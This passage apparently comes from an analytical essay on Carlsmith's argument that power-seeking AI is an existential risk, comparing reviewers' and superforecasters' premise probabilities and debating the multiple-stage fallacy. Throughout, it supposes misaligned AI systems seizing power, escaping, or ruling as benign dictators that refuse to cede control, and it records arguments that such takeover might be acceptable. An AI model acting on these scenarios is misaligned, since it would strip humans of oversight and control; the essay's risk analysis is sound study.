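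The anonymous engineer gave only a 10% chance that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, but a 90% chance of disempowerment if they did. These figures are consistent. According to Carlsmith's summary, the engineer expected warning shots and feedback loops to prevent serious failures, so if one happened anyway, those protections would have failed. The engineer also thought climate change was a misleading comparison, because far more people can emit greenhouse gases than can build an APS system. This is a good point about the first systems, but Carlsmith expected the number of capable developers to grow over time.

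Wallace's reasons explain his low total better than they explain his 75%. He suspected that people will have to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system, and he doubted that they will teach goals with anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the knowledge needed to build these systems would also help align them. So far, the evidence counts against his view, because developers in 2026 still shape their models largely through training data and rewards, and the models plan well enough to complete long tasks. Anyone who rejects his view should raise his 30% for the difficulty of alignment.

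### Reasons for middling and low figures

Levinstein, whose estimate was 50%, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, people voluntarily giving AI systems power, human advantages other than intelligence, and the fact that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

Aligned systems and human advantages would help people keep control. But voluntary handover makes it easier for humanity to lose power, since an AI system doesn't have to defeat people who are glad to give it control. It also makes the loss harder to classify, because Carlsmith doesn't count power that people give away intentionally.

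Tarsney also gave 50%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding the trillion-dollar damage, at 40%, and less sure that losing power would be a catastrophe. If AI systems did disempower people, he thought it plausible that people should already have given them power. For example, humans might have refused any rights to conscious AI systems that deserved them.

Aschenbrenner's 20% rests mainly on his confidence that competition and control of computing power would keep misaligned systems in check. His figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because he says he mostly counted catastrophic disempowerment and left out cases where slightly misaligned systems take over and life goes on much as before. If he had included those cases, he would have given a higher figure for disempowerment and a lower one for catastrophe.

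Multiplying each person's last two figures avoids this difference in counting and gives their probability of catastrophe once the damage has happened: 10% for Aschenbrenner, 22.5% for Garfinkel, 38% for Carlsmith, 40% for Tarsney, 45% for Levinstein and 93% for Kokotajlo.

Thorstad's estimate is about 0.5%, meaning that humanity would permanently lose power in about one of every 200 futures in which AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage. According to Carlsmith's summary, Thorstad was sceptical of permanent disempowerment and wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He has since developed his doubt about instrumental convergence at length, but it bears mainly on premises 3 and 4, so his low estimate here must rest mostly on his scepticism about permanence.

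"Permanent" and "nearly all of humanity" are demanding conditions, and no conqueror has met either. But Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment leaves almost no room for the ways AI might differ, such as backup copies and an economy that no longer needs human workers. It also requires great confidence about a kind of world that nobody has seen. His figure for difficult alignment was even lower, at 0.1%, and lowers his total more than his disempowerment figure does.

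The anonymous computer scientist also put disempowerment far below 1%. The scientist suggested that people might misuse AI before it became dangerous by itself, and that these abuses would provide warnings and feedback. A criminal gang that uses AI to rob banks could lead banks and governments to build defences that later work against a misaligned system. This is a plausible reason for optimism that most discussions of warning shots leave out, though a gang is easier to stop than a system that has copied itself around the world. The scientist also complained that Carlsmith ignored the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment.

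### What would count as disempowerment

Garfinkel had trouble giving a probability because he wasn't sure what counted as disempowerment. He could see that killing or imprisoning everyone would count, and so would persecution by an AI government that took no input from humans, but he found other cases much less clear.

He asked about the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Carlsmith's answer depended on whether the emulations are human and how far people intended the transition. He tends to think of literal emulations of humans as human. If they weren't, and they gained all the power through trades that everyone agreed to but most people would have rejected on reflection, he called it "kind of an edge case", though he added that such cases might well matter in practice.

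Carlsmith said that extinction and AI government were close to the scenarios he mostly imagined. He would add one in which nobody persecutes humans, but they lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on a cosmic scale. He would measure disempowerment by comparing humans' influence over the world's resources with the influence they could have had. By this measure, if AI systems took the rest of the galaxy, people could live comfortably on Earth and still have lost nearly all the influence they could have had.

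A reader who thinks of disempowerment as slavery will probably find it less likely than Carlsmith does, because that scenario is much more specific, but may be more certain that it would be a catastrophe. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from different understandings of the word "disempowerment".

Garfinkel also asked how the loss would happen. Would one group of systems remove a "unit" of human agency one year and another group remove another unit the next, or would a single disaster decide everything? Carlsmith accepted that he should be clearer about this. He thought the piecemeal version could happen, but was more optimistic that people would notice a slow version and coordinate to stop it. He put most weight on two scenarios:

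- Some of the AI systems gain nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage.
- Over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways without coordinating.

This reply is more informative about the 40% than anything in the report. Much of the probability he gave to disempowerment comes from scenarios with a decisive advantage, which his argument doesn't require, or with a loss that is complete within a few years. Someone who rules out both and pictures a loss spread over decades should give a probability well below 40%.

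Garfinkel also had trouble with the trillion-dollar threshold. The damage might come from a financial crash, a leaked pathogen, a war, a policy that slowed growth or the collapse of one very valuable company, and some of these would be much more alarming than others. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous and added that it misses the case where AI systems build their own successful economy and go into space much faster than humans, outgrowing human institutions without damaging anything.

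### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith gave 95% to premise 6, and Kokotajlo, Nanda and Thorstad all went to 98%. Aschenbrenner gave only 50%, for two reasons.

The first concerns which AI systems would manage to take over. He expected people to fight hard against a system with terrible goals, and to win, as the Allies did against the Nazis. He thought they would try much less hard to stop one whose goals were nearly right, so any system that did take over would probably be one people didn't much mind. He imagined a system that tries to maximise GDP and understands what GDP really is, so it doesn't just falsify the statistics. The result might be quite good, except that the system would neglect things like opera. He compared the most likely outcome to the victory of a political party you dislike.

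An invented example shows how this selection works. Suppose 100 futures have trillion-dollar damage, half from slightly misaligned systems and half from severely misaligned ones. People let 25 of the 50 slightly misaligned cases end in takeover because they don't care enough to resist. If they stop 45 of the 50 severe cases, five of the 30 takeovers involve severely misaligned systems. If they can stop only 15, 35 of the 60 takeovers do.

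| | Correction is easy | Correction is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases that end in takeover | 5 | 35 |
| Slight cases that end in takeover | 25 | 25 |
| Probability of disempowerment | 30% | 60% |
| Share of takeovers that are severe | 17% | 58% |

Aschenbrenner's reasoning is sound if correction is as easy as he thinks. Carlsmith disagreed that it is, and thought that in most futures where the first five premises hold, people badly wanted to stop the process but couldn't. The disagreement about premise 6 therefore largely repeats the one about premise 5, so someone who changes their mind about how easy correction is should revise their estimates for both premises.

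The argument also has to hold under the condition that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Aschenbrenner thought slightly misaligned systems could do harm on the scale of climate change, which people have tolerated. But people would probably be less tolerant of systems that had visibly seized power and done that much damage.

Carlsmith also doubted that slight misalignment would stay harmless. GDP tracks human welfare reasonably well today, but it might stop doing so if a powerful system pushed it as high as possible. For example, the system could fill the world with machines that trade with one another and leave little for people to eat. He worried that AI systems would pursue something unrelated to what people care about so effectively that little else survived, not that they would be evil in the way the Nazis were.

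Aschenbrenner's second reason was that AI systems might have better values than humans. He asked why AI training couldn't produce a sophisticated morality, since evolution did so in humans despite being a crude process not directed at morality. He added that a more intelligent system might also be better at working out what is right. Since he had already excluded most of the mild takeovers from his 20%, his 50% for catastrophe depends mainly on this second reason.

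Carlsmith replied that he did not think a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with something like human morality just because its training resembles evolution. He asked whether Aschenbrenner would be unsure whose values were more worth pursuing, his own or those of a system that cared mostly about clicks. Carlsmith thinks the right values for humans depend closely on what humans happen to care about. He granted that someone pessimistic enough about humanity's own future has less to lose from a takeover.

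Garfinkel, at 75%, offered less sweeping reasons for doubt. Competition might force all successful AI systems to develop similar traits, so the future might look much the same whether or not people had aligned them. A misaligned system might also govern well by current standards but refuse to give up power, like a benign dictator. If human values are likely to get worse over time, people today might prefer such a system. Humans might also treat conscious AI systems as slaves and never willingly share power with them, in which case losing power by accident could be morally better than keeping it.

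Carlsmith said that humans who could still direct large resources as they wished would not count as disempowered. This excludes the mildest benign dictators from premise 5 and makes a 95% probability for premise 6 easier to defend. It doesn't answer the point about slavery, which depends on how well humanity would use its power if it kept it.

### The superforecasters

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, started the superforecaster project in 2022. After the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding. Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters and classed ten of them as AI experts. In September 2022, each forecaster, working alone, completed almost the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters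 also added forecasts there. In a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
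| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Multiplying their final medians for the first four gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, close to his 13.5%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether such damage would lead to existential catastrophe. His figures imply a 38% chance that it would, and theirs imply 2%. Most of that gap comes from the disempowerment premise, which they rated eight times less likely than he did.

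Most of the spread in the earlier reviewers' totals came from premises other than disempowerment. The superforecasters' most important disagreement with Carlsmith is over whether people would regain control after serious damage.

The superforecasters' final medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them directly for the overall probability, the median was 1%. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because each median may come from a different person, and the product of medians usually isn't the median of the products.

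Working alone, the 21 respondents gave disempowerment probabilities ranging from 0% to 70%. Three put it at 40% or higher, and seven put it at 1% or below. The median differed little by expertise on this premise, at 13.5% among the AI experts and 15% among the others who gave a clear number.

On the catastrophe premise, however, the experts' median was 20% and the others' was 96.5%. A gap that wide suggests that people understood the question differently. One expert gave 0.1%, which would mean that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would almost certainly not be a catastrophe. A few people may hold that view, but others may have forgotten to assume disempowerment and estimated the overall probability of such a catastrophe. Carlsmith's spreadsheet notes that the anonymous computer scientist may have misread the same premise. The final median of 40% is therefore hard to interpret.

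Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. This is higher than the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's full argument, even after adjusting for the 80% chance they gave of APS systems arriving. They may have thought AGI more dangerous than APS systems, which would support the view that weaker systems are less likely to disempower humanity. But the AGI question also covered 130 more years and didn't require all six of Carlsmith's premises to hold.

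### How much the forecasts should count

Carlsmith lowered his confidence only slightly after the project. He had read some of the superforecasters' written arguments, and they hadn't changed his view much. He was unsure how much to trust their numbers alone on long-range questions, since superforecasters have proved themselves mostly on questions that resolve sooner. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He saw less reason to defer on the catastrophe premise, which is largely a question of ethics.

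He did accept that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his own view, their lower numbers should make him a little less confident. He treated their forecasts like the evidence from markets and academic economists, who don't seem to expect AI to cause explosive growth soon.

His distrust of bare numbers is reasonable here because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2070. But he also pointed out, in the forecasters' favour, that people who agree on the considerations can still disagree about how to weigh them, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing. If so, their numbers might reflect skill that hardly shows in their written reasons.

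Seventeen of the 21 allowed Good Judgment to publish their reviews, so readers can at least look for the reasoning behind individual forecasts. The 5% is only the midpoint of many people's answers. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) argues that published forecasts on AI often leave out the model of the world that produced them. It quotes Lifland, a successful forecaster, as saying that AI safety needs "deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses".

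Carlsmith compared his position with that of experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and still disagreed widely afterwards. A participant replied in the comments that most superforecasters there hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth and that, at least in one subgroup, "barely any arguing happened". This is a reason to read the reviews by Good Judgment's forecasters before giving the 5% much weight, but one person's experience of a different project doesn't show that those forecasters were careless.

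The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried to find out why people disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

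Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Six people in the worried group became less worried, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three had become more hopeful that people would act in time, but had learned nothing that made AI systems look weaker or better behaved. The disempowerment premise also depends on whether people act in time.

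## Whether multiplying premises biases the estimate

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. He suspected that multiplying a long list of premises tends to give estimates that are too low. If Kokotajlo is right, Carlsmith's 5% may reflect the argument's division into six premises as well as Carlsmith's views about AI.

This supposed error is called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, gave it that name in 2016 while criticising a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and given each a 50% chance, which put the overall chance at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance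 of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that forecasters make with such lists:

- They condition too weakly. When they judge a late stage, they picture the world as it looks now, not a world in which all the earlier stages have surprisingly come true.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, because 95% sounds overconfident.
- They forget that the outcome might come about without one of the stages.

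Avoiding extremes matters because small differences compound. If all the premises have the same probability, the totals are:

| Probability of each premise | Total with three premises | Total with six premises |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

Splitting a premise doesn't bias the estimate if the forecaster gives the parts higher probabilities to compensate. For example, a premise with a probability of 81% can become two premises at 90% each. The estimate falls only if people give each premise about the same probability no matter how many premises there are.

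Soares seems to have noticed this bias in his own estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the three-premise version of the argument at 77%. He then guessed at all six premises, including 95% for disempowerment, and got 69%. He thought both totals were too low.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the same habit. A forecaster trying to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% on every premise, which gives about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Soares observed that 5% falls between these two figures. This is weak evidence, because the higher figure is eight times the lower one, and many estimates made in other ways would also fall between them.

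The Trump example is also only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it after Trump had done well, while people don't write about six-stage forecasts for candidates who then lost. Yudkowsky had also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a former participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that its top forecasters broke questions up like this "all the time".

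### Imagining the world of premise 5

The disempowerment premise comes late in the list, so its estimate is especially likely to be wrong if forecasters don't fully condition on the earlier premises. They would learn a lot about the people in charge from the failures this premise takes as given, much as they did about Republican voters from Trump's early primary wins.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world's institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody yet knows which.

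| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of trillion-dollar damage | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of disempowerment after such damage | 10% | 70% |

Four-fifths of the futures with that much damage have weak institutions, so the disempowerment premise should get 58%, which weights the 70% four times as heavily as the 10%. A forecaster who overlooks this link between damage and weak institutions will weight the two equally and give the premise 40%. With Carlsmith's other five probabilities, correcting 40% to 58% would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.4%.

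Carlsmith's report lists weak conditioning as a possible bias, and one of his reasons for going as high as 40% on premise 5 was that a world with so much damage would already be in serious trouble. But he may not have raised the probability enough. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising it, because worlds with trillion-dollar damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed.

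Soares thinks the later probabilities should become extreme for another reason. The future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first few steps of a list written in advance, whoever wrote the list probably understood something important, and the remaining steps deserve more trust.

Carlsmith agreed, and gave the example of someone who predicts that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The prediction deserves almost no credence, but if you do win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to wonder whether the person who made it knew something. For AI, he thought the premises might be linked mainly by a fast or concentrated take-off, general incompetence in society and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He saw less reason to expect a link between how hard alignment is and how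 soon AI arrives or how well people respond.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar problem in another model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that even someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers depend on one another.

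Conditioning can also lower the figure for disempowerment. If the trillion dollars of damage built up over twenty years of theft and sabotage, AI systems were probably too weak during that time to take over quickly. How far to move from 40% depends on which kind of damage the forecaster thinks is most likely.

Weak conditioning can't explain Kokotajlo's mismatch by making his estimate for premise 5 too low, because he already gave that premise 95%. Raising it to 100% would bring the product of his premises to only 46%. To reach his overall estimate of 65% while keeping his 77% for the arrival of APS systems, he would need to give the other five premises an average of about 97%, up from about 89%. Otherwise, about a third of the risk he sees must come from scenarios that the six premises leave out.

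According to Carlsmith's summary, Kokotajlo also had a reason for a high total that doesn't depend on the premises, which is that forecasters should defer at least a little to the pessimists. Carlsmith sketched an argument of this kind in his exchange with Soares. He asked how likely AGI is by 2070, and how likely Yudkowsky and his colleagues are to be right about what follows. If a forecaster answers 65% and 20%, and the pessimists put the risk at 90%, the futures where both hold contribute 11.7% on their own, more than twice Carlsmith's total.

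This argument is short, but the 20% depends on several conditions. For the pessimists to be right, alignment has to be hard, people have to deploy dangerous systems anyway, and efforts to regain control have to fail. Carlsmith pointed out in his report that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold. He added that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

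### Routes that skip a premise

Carlsmith concedes the third mistake. He calls his estimate a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false. For example, a developer might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that nobody wanted to deploy might escape, or one that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He had allowed a percentage point or two for such cases.

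Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a lower bound only in the sense that a catastrophe of any kind is at least as probable as one that happens in a particular way. If his figures for the premises are too high, the true risk could still be below 5%.

Soares thought the omitted routes mattered more. Carlsmith replied that they didn't come close to accounting for most of the risk, since nearly every story of this kind of catastrophe includes the last three premises. This is a good defence of the disempowerment premise, because it is hard to see how power-seeking AI could ruin humanity's future while people kept their power. It is a weaker defence of the damage premise, which Carlsmith said in his reply to Garfinkel misses the case where AI systems outgrow human institutions without damaging anything.

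Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, which is 5–10 percentage points below the 35–40% risk he gave for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Some of the difference may come from human misuse of AI, which Carlsmith's argument deliberately excludes.

### Does survival need many things to go right?

Carlsmith had also restated his premises in positive form, so that each described something going well, and estimated a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this does nothing about the bias. Catastrophe in the original requires all six premises to be true, so in the restatement humanity is safe if any one of six things goes well. A forecaster who gives each of them a 50% chance will get a 63 in 64 chance of safety, which is equivalent to the original's 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

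Carlsmith said he mainly wanted to help readers who think scepticism is more virtuous and therefore give low probabilities to any claim they are shown. His restatement does test for this tendency.

Soares proposed a different positive argument, in which survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. To survive until 2070, he suggested, humanity needs:

- at least 20 years to prepare;
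- a fairly easy alignment problem;
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give the three conditions for survival probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He used them to show that the same modest uncertainty can produce a low or high risk estimate, depending on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

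Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. People might survive with only ten years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has an even chance otherwise. The probability of survival is then

22.5% + (77.5% × 50%) = 61%

So the low figure depends mostly on treating helpful conditions as essential. Carlsmith's premises are closer to essential for the catastrophe he describes, so his list is the better one to multiply. He thinks arguments differ in how many separate conditions they require, and that a good formulation should show this number without inflating it. He considers three premises close to the minimum, because AI could arrive without being hard to align, and people could cope with AI that is hard to align.

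Lifland reached a similar worry by analogy with board games. Good players look for "win conditions", which are reachable positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, the equivalent is the safe state he wanted forecasters to consider, in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He described one possible route to it, in which the main developers agree to slow down while aligned systems weaker than APS systems watch for dangerous systems and help with a great deal of alignment research.

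This way of thinking makes it easier to remember that there may be many developers. Suppose 20 developers each build an APS system, and each system has only a 5% chance of disempowering humanity. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of the 20 disempowers humanity is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

But the chances probably aren't independent, and here giving too little weight to earlier successes exaggerates the danger. If the first ten systems are safe, their developers have probably found a method that works, so the next ten are likely to be safer. Lifland's question helps a forecaster consider later developers, but multiplying their risks can go wrong in the same way as multiplying Carlsmith's premises.

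Carlsmith thought asking about "win states" more broadly would bring in too much, including misuse, other threats to humanity and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that this would be harder, but still wanted forecasters to estimate both ways and reconcile the results.

### The superforecasters' two totals

Good Judgment added a question about this bias to its superforecasters' form, asking them whether the product of their six probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly for the whole scenario, and in which direction.

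The gap between the group's final totals, 0.2% from multiplying the medians and 1% when asked directly, seems to support Yudkowsky. But three perfectly consistent forecasters can produce a similar gap with only two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

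Multiplying the medians for the two premises gives 1%, though the median total is 9%.

The earlier round, in which 21 superforecasters worked alone, had the opposite result. Their median estimates for the premises multiply to about 0.9%, but their median overall estimate was 0.3%. If multiplying premises reliably lowered the estimate, the product should have been the smaller number. The group medians are therefore poor evidence for the bias, and a fair test would compare each person's product with their own overall estimate.

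### Replacing single numbers with distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates argues that the usual totals are too high. Bates, a health economist, borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely we are to be alone in the universe. He surveyed 42 readers of three online AI-risk forums with questions based on Carlsmith's premises. His version assumed that AGI would arrive, set no deadline and excluded cases where people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

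A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while a few were above 50%. Bates took 1.6% as his best single estimate. He explains that the results are lopsided because a high answer can't cancel a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise that.

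Readers objected to the way Bates averaged the results. His 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low results a lot of influence. The ordinary average is 9.65%. One reader imagined a gamble with a chance of success that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Someone deciding whether to bet should use the ordinary average, 25%, but Bates's method gives about 9%. The objection seems right for anyone who wants the probability of catastrophe, and using the ordinary average removes most of the fall in the estimate.

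Another objection is that the method mixes answers from different people. Suppose Aida gives each of the six premises a probability of 10%, for a product of one in a million, and Bjorn gives each 99%, for a product of 94%. The average of their products is 47%. If a computer instead picks the answer for each premise at random from one of the two, the average product is 2.6%, because most draws combine Bjorn's high probabilities for some premises with Aida's low ones for others.

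Bates called this the strongest argument against his method. When he kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose to about 17%. He also tried dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and his preferred average rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers. If some of the respondents who gave them conditioned badly, the method gives their mistake extra weight.

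In Bates's survey, respondents who called themselves experts thought there was about a three in four chance that people would fail to stop a misbehaving AI system from taking over, while the others gave roughly even odds. This was the only large difference between the groups. Bates also found that this question separated the high-risk results from the low-risk ones more than almost any other question did. However, only 14 respondents called themselves experts, and people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

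### How far the estimate moves

The charge justifies raising Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, but not to anything near Soares's. Premise 1 has no earlier premise to condition on, so its 65% can stay. Suppose Carlsmith's probabilities for the next four premises were too low, and should have been 90%, 50%, 80% and 60% instead of 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%. The total would then be about 13%, or roughly 15% after adding his percentage point or two for other routes.

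That correction is large, since it assumes Carlsmith erred in the same direction four times. A smaller correction, raising only the disempowerment premise to 60% and adding the other routes, gives about 9%. His revised estimate of more than 10% is consistent with a correction between these two, though he reached it by imagining how he would feel once APS systems existed.

Most of the remaining gap between the estimate and Soares's 77% comes from disagreement about AI and people. Carlsmith told Soares that it was the sum of many moderate differences, because he was more hopeful about the difficulty of alignment, the speed of take-off, the competence of society and people's ability to correct failures. Soares replied that keeping such differences from lowering the total takes skill at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and that he saw no evidence of this skill in the report. But a person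 can hold moderate views on all these questions because the evidence is mixed, in which case a moderate probability for each premise is correct.

The charge could make a bigger proportional difference to the superforecasters' estimate than to Carlsmith's. His 40% for disempowerment can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, to 100%. If the superforecasters' 5% should have been 20%, the product of their medians would quadruple, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Anyone who gives 5% expects people to regain control in 19 out of 20 worlds where they have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, and should be able to explain what would change after the damage.
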